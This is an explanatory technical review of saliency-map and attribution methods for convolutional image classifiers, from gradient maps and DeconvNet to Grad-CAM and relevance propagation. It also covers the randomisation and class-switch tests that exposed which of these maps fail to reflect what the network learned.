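# Saliency Maps for Convolutional Networks: Their Documented Failures and Their Use Today

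## How the early saliency maps are computed

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image, intended to show how much each pixel or region mattered to a model's output. If a classifier labels a photograph "Pomeranian", the map for that label might be bright over the dog's face and dark over the grass around it. An attribution method is any procedure that assigns importance values to a model's input features. Attribution methods produce saliency maps when the input is an image, but the features can also be words or the letters of a DNA sequence.

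In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network, won the ImageNet image classification contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up, but researchers had little insight into how such networks reached their decisions. According to *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024), the networks are hard to understand because their computation is too long to follow and their inputs, single pixels, mean little on their own. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) dates the first visualisations of convolutional networks to 2013, when two papers appeared a month apart.

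The maps that grew out of those papers raise the questions of whether their users have since abandoned them and which failures researchers have documented for each map. Both questions depend on faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the model used. Bau reports that some maps scarcely change when random weights replace trained ones, and that Grad-CAM, one of the later maps, was still in wide use in 2024. A finding about one method may not apply to another, because their arithmetic differs, sometimes by a single step.

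### What the network computes

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels enters a network as 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights learned in training. Each filter slides across the image, and at every position the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. Each filter's sums form a grid called a feature map, which has high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studied a network whose first layer had 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and so produced 96 feature maps.

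The network then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero: $\mathrm{relu}(x) = \max(x, 0)$. Some layers then apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and so shrinks the feature map. Later layers repeat these operations on the previous layer's feature maps, and their filters respond to larger and more specific things. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects such as keyboards.

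The last layers combine everything into one number per class, the class score or logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores $S_c$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{c'} \exp S_{c'}}$$

The gradient of a class score is the list of its derivatives with respect to all the input numbers. If the derivative at some pixel value is 0.03, a small rise in that value raises the score by about 0.03 times the rise, provided all other input values stay the same. Backpropagation computes all 150,528 derivatives in one backward pass. It starts with 1 at the chosen class score and works back through the layers, multiplying by each layer's derivatives according to the chain rule. Training uses the same procedure to compute derivatives with respect to the weights. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and the computation continues back to the pixels.

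### The plain gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out to rank the pixels of a given image $I_0$ by their influence on the score of a class $c$. They began with a case that has an obvious answer. Suppose the score is linear,

$$S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c,$$

where $I$ is the image as one long vector, $w_c$ a vector of weights of the same length and $b_c$ a constant. The size of each weight then measures the importance of its pixel.

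The score of a deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it. The first-order Taylor expansion around $I_0$ is

$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^\top (I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

This has the same form as the linear model, with the derivatives at $I_0$ in place of the weights. The derivatives apply only to this image, since a different image gives a different $w$.

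Two more steps turn the vector into a picture. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative, so that a pixel whose increase would lower the score counts as much as one whose increase would raise it. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and they kept the largest:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| w_{h(i,j,k)} \right|$$

Here $h(i,j,k)$ is the index in the vector of colour channel $k$ of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. A pixel whose channels have derivatives of 0.02, −0.07 and 0.01 gets the value 0.07. The result, the plain gradient map, marks the pixels where a small change would move the class score the most. Simonyan and colleagues expected those pixels to lie on the object.

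"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" computes its saliency maps from the class score rather than the probability. The paper explains this choice when it describes generating artificial images that maximise a class's output. A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Images generated by maximising the probability were also less distinct.

They used the expectation about object location in the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge of 2013 (ILSVRC-2013), whose localisation task requires a box around the object as well as the name of its class. They had trained their network on 1.2 million images with class labels but no boxes. For each of the five highest-scoring classes, they computed a gradient map. They took the pixels above the map's 95th percentile as a sample of the object and those below the 30th percentile as a sample of the background,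 and fitted a colour model to each sample. GraphCut, an existing segmentation algorithm, then divided the whole image into object and background by colour. This step was needed because the map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, and colour helps to extend the region to the rest. They submitted the box around the largest connected region.

The method had a top-5 error of 46.4%, meaning that none of its five guesses was right for 46.4% of test images. The winner, which did train with location labels, had 29.9%. Simonyan and colleagues' 2012 entry, a fully supervised localisation system tested on the same dataset, had 50.0%. The bright pixels of a gradient map therefore carry enough information about where objects are to beat that system with the help of a colour segmenter. The test does not measure faithfulness, because a network can also rely on things outside the object.

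### DeconvNet and occlusion maps

Zeiler and Fergus ran a convolutional network's operations in reverse to find which pattern in an image had caused a particular unit inside the network to respond. They called the reversed network a deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet. Zeiler had earlier proposed such networks as a way of learning without labels, but here the DeconvNet does no learning and is used only to examine a trained network.

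The procedure begins with an ordinary forward pass. The experimenter then picks one activation, sets all others in its layer to zero and passes the remaining value back through the layers to the pixels, applying three operations at each layer. The first is unpooling. Max pooling discards the position of the value it keeps, so the forward pass records these positions in "switches", and the backward pass uses them to put each value back in its place. The second operation is a ReLU, which removes negative values. Zeiler and Fergus included it because forward feature maps are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either. The third is filtering with the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

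Because the switches come from one image, the result looks like a piece of that image, with its parts weighted by their contribution to the chosen activation. Zeiler and Fergus projected the nine strongest activations of each feature map in this way. For one layer-5 map, the nine image patches seemed to have nothing in common, but the projections showed grass in the background of all of them.

They also used the pictures to find faults in AlexNet's design. The first-layer filters covered very high and very low spatial frequencies but little in between, and the second layer showed aliasing, a false pattern that arises when filters sample an image too sparsely. They shrank the first-layer filters from 11 to 7 pixels and moved them in steps of 2 pixels instead of 4. A single network with these changes had a top-5 error of 16.5% on the validation images, compared with the 18.2% that AlexNet's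 designers reported. This improvement came from seeing what filters detect in general, not from explaining why a network gave a particular image its label.

For that purpose the same paper introduced a method without any backward pass, the occlusion map. A grey square moves across the image, and at each position the experimenter runs the network on the partly covered picture and notes the output. If $x^{(i,j)}$ is image $x$ with the square at position $(i,j)$, the map is

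$$O_{ij} = S_c(x) - S_c\!\left(x^{(i,j)}\right),$$

which is large where the covered part had supported the class. Zeiler and Fergus themselves plotted the probability of the correct class and not the class score, so in their pictures an important region shows up as a dip.

They wanted to know whether a network identifies the object or relies on its surroundings, and they printed three examples. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball remained visible, the prediction became "tennis ball". For a photograph of a car, the strongest layer-5 feature map responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel. In a scene with several people and an Afghan hound, the strongest feature map responded to the human faces, but the classification depended on the dog. The last two cases show that the most active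 feature in a network does not always determine the label.

Zeiler and Fergus also used the grey square to check their DeconvNet projections. Activity in a feature map dropped strongly when the square covered the region shown in the corresponding projection, which they took as validation. This supports the claim that the projections show what excites a feature map, which is narrower than the claim that they explain the network's final decision.

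Bau points out that occlusion requires hundreds of runs of the network for a single image. It also requires choosing what to cover each square with. Convolutional networks are sensitive to edges, so a uniform grey patch might itself act as a feature. Grün and colleagues describe a variant by Zhou and colleagues that fills the square with random pixel values instead. A method that uses a single backward pass avoids both the repeated runs and the choice of patch.

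### Three ways back through a ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues showed that the DeconvNet and ordinary backpropagation are nearly the same procedure. In a convolutional layer, both apply the flipped filters. In a max-pooling layer, the DeconvNet's switches send the signal to the same position as the derivative does. The two procedures differ only at the ReLU. Let $X$ be the value that entered the ReLU on the forward pass and $R$ the signal that arrives from the layer above on the backward pass, and let $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equal 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Backpropagation passes on $R \cdot \mathbf{1}(X > 0)$, while the DeconvNet passes on $R \cdot \mathbf{1}(R > 0)$.

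Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, imposed both conditions at once and called the result guided backpropagation:

$$R \cdot \mathbf{1}(X > 0) \cdot \mathbf{1}(R > 0)$$

Four units with made-up values are enough to show the difference.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input to the ReLU | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Forward output | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
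| Backward signal from above | 1 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Gradient passes on | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| DeconvNet passes on | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit B was off during the forward pass. A slight change to its input of −1 would still have given an output of 0, so the true derivative is zero. The DeconvNet still passes the signal of 2 back through B, because its rule depends only on the sign of the signal from the layer above. Unit C was on, and its signal of −1 means that a higher value there would lower the class score. The gradient keeps this negative signal, while the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation set it to zero. Guided backpropagation passes back only the signal at unit A, which was on and has a positive signal.

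Springenberg and colleagues introduced the new rule because their network had no max pooling and therefore no switches to record. Without switches, the DeconvNet still gave usable pictures for the lowest layers but no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher ones. They argued that a unit in a high layer responds to many different patterns, so no single picture can show what activates it, and a visualisation has to depend on the particular image. The new rule ties the visualisation to the image through the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs from the forward pass. It also deletes negative signals, which removes the influence of neurons that lower the activation under study.

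To compare the methods fairly, they inserted max pooling into the trained network, which gave the DeconvNet its switches. Guided backpropagation produced equally clear pictures with and without switches, while the DeconvNet failed completely without them. Because the late insertion might have put the DeconvNet at a disadvantage, they repeated the comparison on a network that had used max pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures. A later survey, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), compared guided backpropagation with the plain gradient on ResNet34 and found that it gave fewer pixels high scores and produced a slightly sharper picture. All these comparisons judged the pictures by eye, and none tested whether the sharper picture was also the more faithful one.

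Springenberg and colleagues noted that neither the DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient. Both are modified backpropagation methods, which replace the gradient with another backward rule.

### Dividing the score among the pixels

A derivative measures how the score would change if a pixel changed, not how much that pixel contributes to the current score. For example, the score $S = 5x_1 + 0.1x_2$ has derivatives 5 and 0.1, so a gradient map gives the first input fifty times the value of the second. But at $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 100$, the entire score of 10 comes from the second input.

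Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to give each pixel $d$ a relevance $R_d$ so that the relevances add up approximately to the prediction, $f(x) \approx \sum_d R_d$. Positive values represent evidence for the class and negative values evidence against it. They rejected derivatives at the image for this purpose because a function's output and its slope at the same point have no direct relationship. The slope may also point towards a nearby peak or trough, while they wanted to explain the prediction relative to the boundary $f(x) = 0$, where the classifier is most uncertain.

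Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the whole output as the relevance of the last neuron and hands it down layer by layer. The total stays the same at each step, which Bach and colleagues compare to a conservation law. Suppose neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds neuron $j$ through weight $w_{ij}$. Its contribution is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and it receives a proportional share of $j$'s relevance:

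$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_h z_{hj}}\, R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

If two neurons contribute 6 and −2 to a neuron with relevance 4, they receive relevance of 6 and −2. When contributions nearly cancel, their sum is close to zero, and dividing by it makes the shares very large. With contributions of 3.01 and −3, the sum is 0.01, and for the same relevance of 4 the neurons receive 1,204 and −1,200.

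Bach and colleagues proposed two remedies. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator,

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j,$$

where $z_j$ is the sum of all contributions to $j$ together with its bias, the constant that the neuron adds to its inputs. Some relevance leaks away at each layer as a result. The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

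$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j^{+}} + \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{z_j^{-}} \right), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts. For contributions of 6 and −2 and a relevance of 4, setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ gives shares of 8 and −4, and setting $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ gives 4 and 0. The user can adjust the two constants to change how much weight negative evidence has. Layer-wise relevance propagation is therefore a family of rules, which Bach and colleagues defined by the constraints that a rule must satisfy.

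A simpler formula covers part of the family. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, observed that saliency maps improve substantially if one multiplies the gradient by the input:

$$x_d \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_d}$$

Gradient times input is the first-order Taylor estimate of how much the score would decrease if the input value were set to zero. For the two-input score above, it gives 0 and 10, which is the division one would want.

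Shrikumar and colleagues also proved that basic layer-wise relevance propagation reduces to gradient times input under three conditions: the activation functions are piecewise linear, as the ReLU is, the denominators include the biases, and $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The reason is a cancellation. For an active ReLU $j$ the denominator is its own activation $a_j$. Relevance that travels from neuron $k$ through the active neurons $j$ to neuron $i$ is then

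$$\sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j} \cdot \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k}\, R_k = a_i \left( \sum_j w_{ij} w_{jk} \right) \frac{R_k}{a_k}.$$

The intermediate activation $a_j$ cancels. If $k$ is the output and its relevance equals its activation, the last fraction is 1. This leaves the activation of $i$ times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. Inactive ReLUs receive zero under both the epsilon rule and the gradient calculation. With a tiny $\varepsilon$, the epsilon rule is therefore a true-gradient method. The proof does not extend to the alpha-beta rule, which belongs with the modified backpropagation methods.

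### Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad

The gradient for an input can be zero even when that input affected the output, and multiplying the gradient by the input still gives zero. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a network that has two inputs and one hidden ReLU. When both inputs are 0, the ReLU is on and the output is 0.5. When both are −1, the ReLU is off and the output is 0.1. Changing the inputs from 0 to −1 lowers the output by 0.4, yet both derivatives at −1 are zero. Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activation with its value for a chosen reference input and divides up the difference. In this example, it assigns a third of the −0.4 to one input and two thirds to the other.

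Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, also needs a reference but keeps the true gradient. The reference is a baseline image $x^0$, usually all black or all grey. The value for pixel $d$, as Bau presents the method, is

$$\mathrm{IG}_d(x) = \left(x_d - x_d^0\right) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\!\left(x^0 + t\,(x - x^0)\right)}{\partial x_d}\, dt.$$

The image fades in from the baseline as $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The integral is the average of the pixel's derivative over the fade, and the factor in front is the total change in the pixel. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at evenly spaced values of $t$.

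For example, let the score be $S(x) = 1 - \mathrm{relu}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both give zero. Along the path from a baseline of 0 to $x = 2$, the derivative is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying this average by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives 1, the full change in the score.

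In general, the Integrated Gradients values of all pixels add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x^0)$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus for line integrals. Bau considers this the method's main justification, because it splits any prediction, measured from the baseline, into a sum with one term per pixel. For a linear score and a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients is identical to gradient times input.

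SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, deals with a different defect, the speckled look of gradient maps. Derivatives can vary a good deal between images that look the same to a person. SmoothGrad makes $n$ copies of the image, adds random noise to each, computes a map $M$ for each copy and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} M(x + g_m)$$

Each $g_m$ is an independent sample of Gaussian noise whose standard deviation the user sets. Averaging tends to cancel fluctuations that differ from copy to copy and preserve what the copies share. The base map $M$ is usually the plain gradient map, but it can be another map.

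### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM assigns importance to the feature maps of a late convolutional layer rather than to single pixels. Its forerunner is the class activation map, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2015. Grün and colleagues explain that class activation maps require a network that averages each of its last feature maps to a single number just before the output layer. The class score is then a weighted sum of those averages. If $h^k$ is the $k$-th feature map and $w_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$, the class activation map is $\sum_k w_k^c h^k$. This is the same weighted sum without the averaging, so it keeps a separate value for each position.

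Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to work without this restriction. Where a network has no such weights, they use the average gradient of the class score over the feature map:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial h_{ij}^k}, \qquad L_{ij} = \mathrm{relu}\!\left( \sum_k \alpha_k h_{ij}^k \right)$$

$Z$ is the number of positions in the feature map. The ReLU keeps only regions that count in favour of the class, and Grad-CAM then enlarges the small grid $L$ to the size of the image. In the kind of network that Zhou and colleagues required, each derivative equals $w_k^c / Z$, so Grad-CAM reproduces the class activation map up to a constant factor and the final ReLU.

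The backward pass in Grad-CAM stops at the chosen layer, before reaching the pixels, so the map is coarse. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the last feature maps measure 6 by 6 after pooling, so one cell corresponds to a block of about 37 by 37 pixels in the image. The argument for stopping at an internal layer is that each feature there summarises a region and a pattern, which means more to a person than a pixel does. Bau thinks a fuzzy map is often good enough to locate the relevant part of an image, but adds that averaging the gradient has no simple theoretical basis like that of Integrated Gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues supported Grad-CAM with applications and studies with human participants.

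Guided Grad-CAM is meant to recover the fine detail missing from the Grad-CAM map. It enlarges that map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map for the same class. The Grad-CAM map acts as a soft mask that emphasises the region favouring the class, and all the sharp edges and textures within that region come from guided backpropagation.

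## Experiments with randomised weights, shuffled labels and switched classes

If a saliency map reflects how a network reached a decision, the map should change when the network or the decision changes. Researchers test this in three ways. The weight randomisation test replaces some or all of a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the maps from before and after. The label randomisation test compares the maps of a network trained on correctly labelled images with those of a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. The class-switch test compares the maps for two classes, such as "cat" and "dog", for the same network and image.

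A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a method always highlighted the most prominent object the network detected, whatever class the user asked about. Its maps would probably change if random weights destroyed the network's ability to detect objects, but its maps for "cat" and "dog" would be identical. Passing is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a program that printed new random noise each time would pass all three tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes the two randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient.

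### Switching the class

Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), compared the plain gradient map, the DeconvNet and DeSaliNet, which closely resembles guided backpropagation. In all three, the backward pass starts at a chosen neuron, such as the class score for "cat", and uses a record of the forward pass: the max-pooling switches and, except in the DeconvNet, the ReLU pattern. The record depends only on the image and the network, so choosing a different class changes the starting neuron but not the record.

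To test how much the starting neuron mattered, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran AlexNet on a photograph of a house and kept the record of that forward pass fixed. They started the backward pass from the most active neuron, from a random neuron and from a random mixture of all neurons. The resulting pictures barely differed, especially for the deepest layers, and this was also true of the plain gradient. They concluded that the plain gradient map and DeSaliNet highlight whatever foreground object the network detects, and that a user cannot make the map highlight a different object by choosing a different class.

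Another of their experiments fits this conclusion. They passed the maps to a segmentation algorithm and compared the results with the true outlines of the objects in 4,276 photographs. More than half of the object categories were not among the network's training classes, yet AlexNet's plain gradient map led to an average overlap of 57% with the true object region. The DeconvNet reached 48%, hardly better than the 46% for a map with the same blurred blob for every picture. The gradient map therefore helped locate many objects for which the network had no class score.

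Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) reached a different conclusion about the plain gradient in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They used VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 16 layers of weights, to compute maps of a tabby cat photograph for the highest-scoring class and for classes picked at random. The plain gradient map changed greatly from class to class, while the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same.

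They then repeated the comparison on 10,000 ImageNet images. For each image they picked two classes at random, computed a map for each class and measured the Euclidean distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for DeconvNet and guided backpropagation. They also made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, but the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps again stayed almost the same.

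Both studies found that the pictures produced by DeconvNet and guided backpropagation-style methods hardly depend on the class. Their disagreement about the plain gradient may come from how they compared the maps. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared them by eye, whereas Nie and colleagues also measured distances between pixel values. Because plain gradient maps are speckled, two of them can differ at nearly every pixel and still cover the same object. The distance was also large in a VGG-16 with random weights, whose class scores have no meaning. A large distance therefore shows that the map depends on the class score, but not that it marks the pixels that matter for that class.

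### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed weight randomisation and label randomisation as general tests for attribution methods. They argued that the weights contain everything a network has learned, so a map that stays the same after the weights are randomised cannot help anyone find faults in the trained model.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in two ways. Cascading randomisation replaces the weights one layer at a time, from the output layer back towards the image, until no trained weights remain. Layer-by-layer randomisation replaces the weights of a single layer and keeps the trained weights in all the others, which isolates the map's dependence on that layer. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution and got the same results with a uniform one.

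The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier randomised in 17 steps, one block of layers at a time. The experiments also used two small networks on two simpler datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the pictures of clothing in Fashion-MNIST. One network had two convolutional layers and classified 99.2% of MNIST test images correctly. The other was a multilayer perceptron, a network without convolutions, which reached 98.7%.

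To compare maps, Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity:

- The Spearman rank correlation of the signed values is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.
- The Spearman rank correlation of the absolute values disregards whether a pixel counts for or against the class.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the local patterns of brightness and contrast in two pictures.
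- The HOG similarity is the correlation between two histograms of oriented gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each small block of a picture.

They checked these measures by comparing the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise. All four gave averages very close to zero, so a clearly higher value indicates that two maps have something in common.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps both changed as the network lost its trained weights, and Adebayo and colleagues list both methods as passing. However, whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure used, because its SSIM values on Inception v3 were among the highest, close to those of guided backpropagation, which failed.

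**Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.** Adebayo and colleagues reported that these maps did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers they randomised. They also tested guided backpropagation on an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones. The map from a trained Inception v4 was virtually indistinguishable from the map from the same network with entirely random weights. Later work found an error, discussed below, in the code behind these results.

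For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the results depended on whether the comparison kept the sign of the values. In one example, the shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 were given random weights. The rank correlation of absolute values, the SSIM and the HOG similarity also remained high, but the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

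This happens because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 10, and the trained network's derivatives at these pixels are 3, −2, 2 and 1. Gradient times input gives 0, 0, 2 and 10. If random weights change the derivatives to −1, 4, 3 and −2, the products become 0, 0, 3 and −20. The pixels keep the same order by absolute value, because the zeros stay zero and the brightest pixel still has the largest product, but by signed value the brightest pixel moves from first to last.

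Adebayo and colleagues tested this explanation by multiplying an image by random vectors instead of gradients. The structure of the image dominated the product, especially when many of its pixels were zero, as in MNIST's black backgrounds. A display of absolute values therefore shows the outline of the object whether or not the network has learned anything. A display with separate colours for positive and negative values reveals the change, but only if the viewer looks at the signs as well as the outline.

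The layer-by-layer experiments had similar results. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps remained almost unchanged whichever layer had random weights, and Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps again preserved the visible structure of the image.

### Shuffling the training labels

Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST to produce networks that had well-trained weights but had not learned how images relate to their labels. They trained their two small networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. Since no pattern connected the images with these labels, the networks had to memorise them, and they did no better than guessing on new images.

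The test compares the maps of networks trained on shuffled labels with those of networks trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same map as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the map could not have explained how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

With shuffled labels, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Grad-CAM maps also changed, breaking up into more disconnected patches. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly, unlike in the weight test, but the map for a handwritten 0 still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a viewer who did not know about the shuffled labels could have found it plausible. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps mostly changed sign but kept the digit's shape. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could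 mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

The label test was narrower than the weight test, since it used only small networks and simple images. One of the paper's reviewers also doubted the test's logic, because a network may memorise an image using the same features that help to classify it. NIPS published the comment on its reviews page for *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

### The comparison with an edge detector

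An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no training data and no classifier, so its output cannot explain a classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues compared edge detector output with saliency maps for the same photographs and found that some of the maps were strikingly similar to it. Maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled it most.

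This resemblance makes it risky to judge maps by eye. An edge detector applied to a photograph of a bird outlines the bird, which is what a person would expect the classifier to use, so a viewer may take the outline as confirmation that the classifier does use it. In the earlier comparisons between guided backpropagation and other methods, a sharp, recognisable object counted in a method's favour, but an edge detector can produce one too.

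To explain where the edges come from, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network small enough to work out by hand. It applies one 3 by 3 filter $w$ to a grey image $x$, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up:

$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{relu}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

Here $(w * x)_{ij}$ is the filter's output at position $(i,j)$. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the ReLU at that position is on and 0 if it is off. Away from the border of the image, the derivative at a pixel is

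$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}.$$

The derivative depends on the image only through which of the nine ReLUs around the pixel are on. In a uniform area, such as a clear sky, the filter has the same output everywhere, so the nine ReLUs are either all on or all off. The derivative is then either the sum of all nine weights or zero across the whole area. At an edge, some ReLUs are on and others off, so the derivative is the sum of only some of the weights. The edge therefore stands out in the map even if the weights are random.

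This calculation concerns the plain gradient, which passed the randomisation tests. It shows that edges in a map can come from a network's convolutional structure rather than from anything the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues only suggested that something similar might happen in deeper networks. The reviews published by NIPS include the objection that a one-layer convolutional network is little more than an edge detector, so a map full of edges would explain it correctly.

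For contrast, they considered a linear model, whose gradient is the list of its weights. With random weights, the gradient map is white noise, so the plain gradient clearly passes the weight test in this model. Integrated Gradients gives a noisy version of the input image, which remains visible for the same reason as in the large network.

### An error in the code and some misreadings

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) reports different guided backpropagation maps from those in the 2018 paper and traces the difference to a programming error in the earlier code. The error had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps unchanged even when the randomisation reached the early layers. Before publication, a NIPS reviewer had noticed a related problem in the draft, where the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation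 maps beside them. Guided Grad-CAM is the product of the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, so it should be zero wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero.

Without the error, guided backpropagation still fails the weight test, but less broadly than Adebayo and colleagues reported. Sixt and colleagues found that its maps stay the same when the last layer of VGG-16 has random weights. Nie and colleagues had already found that the map hardly changed when they kept VGG-16's trained convolutional layers and randomised the fully connected layers at the end. When they randomised only the first convolutional layer, the map became blurry.

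They also compared a trained VGG-16 with one that had random weights. With random weights, guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the photograph, whereas the trained network's filters removed much of the background. Guided backpropagation maps therefore depend on the trained filters of the convolutional layers. They hardly depend on the final layers, even though those layers determine which class the network chooses.

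The evidence against Guided Grad-CAM is less certain. Grad-CAM maps change when the weights do, so a correctly computed product of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation should change at least in which regions are bright. Sixt and colleagues did not analyse Guided Grad-CAM, so their paper does not show how it performs without the error. The fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM maps still comes from guided backpropagation and has the same weakness.

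Some later papers misstate which methods failed the 2018 tests by Adebayo and colleagues. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, include "vanilla" backpropagation, the plain gradient, among the methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues list it as passing, and its maps changed in both of their tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits them with showing that deconvolution fails the weight test, but they did not evaluate the DeconvNet.

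The 2018 paper is therefore not evidence that gradient maps in general are independent of the model. Adebayo and colleagues hoped that it would lead to more rigorous evaluation of new methods, "rather than a verdict on existing methods."

### Relevance propagation, DeconvNet and DeepLIFT

Sixt and colleagues tested a wide range of modified backpropagation methods to see whether guided backpropagation was an isolated case. The methods included the DeconvNet, DeepLIFT and several rules of layer-wise relevance propagation. They applied them to VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. They used 200 validation images.

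In their class-switch test, they used the SSIM to compare the map for an image's true class with the map for a class picked at random. For most modified backpropagation methods, the SSIM was very close to 1, so the two maps were almost identical. For the other methods, it was between 0.4 and 0.8.

In one example, Sixt and colleagues used the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which passes back only positive contributions. They computed VGG-16's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph and scaled both to run from 0 to 1. The total absolute difference between the maps, measured by the L1 norm, was 0.000371. A user would have seen practically the same map for the cat as for the dog.

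The weight test produced the same two groups. Sixt and colleagues randomised VGG-16 from the last layer towards the first, and the methods that had failed the class-switch test kept an SSIM close to 1 even after some convolutional layers were randomised. With some of the rules, randomising the last layer occasionally reversed the sign of the whole map. To avoid counting this as a change, Sixt and colleagues also compared the original map with the inverted one and used the higher SSIM.

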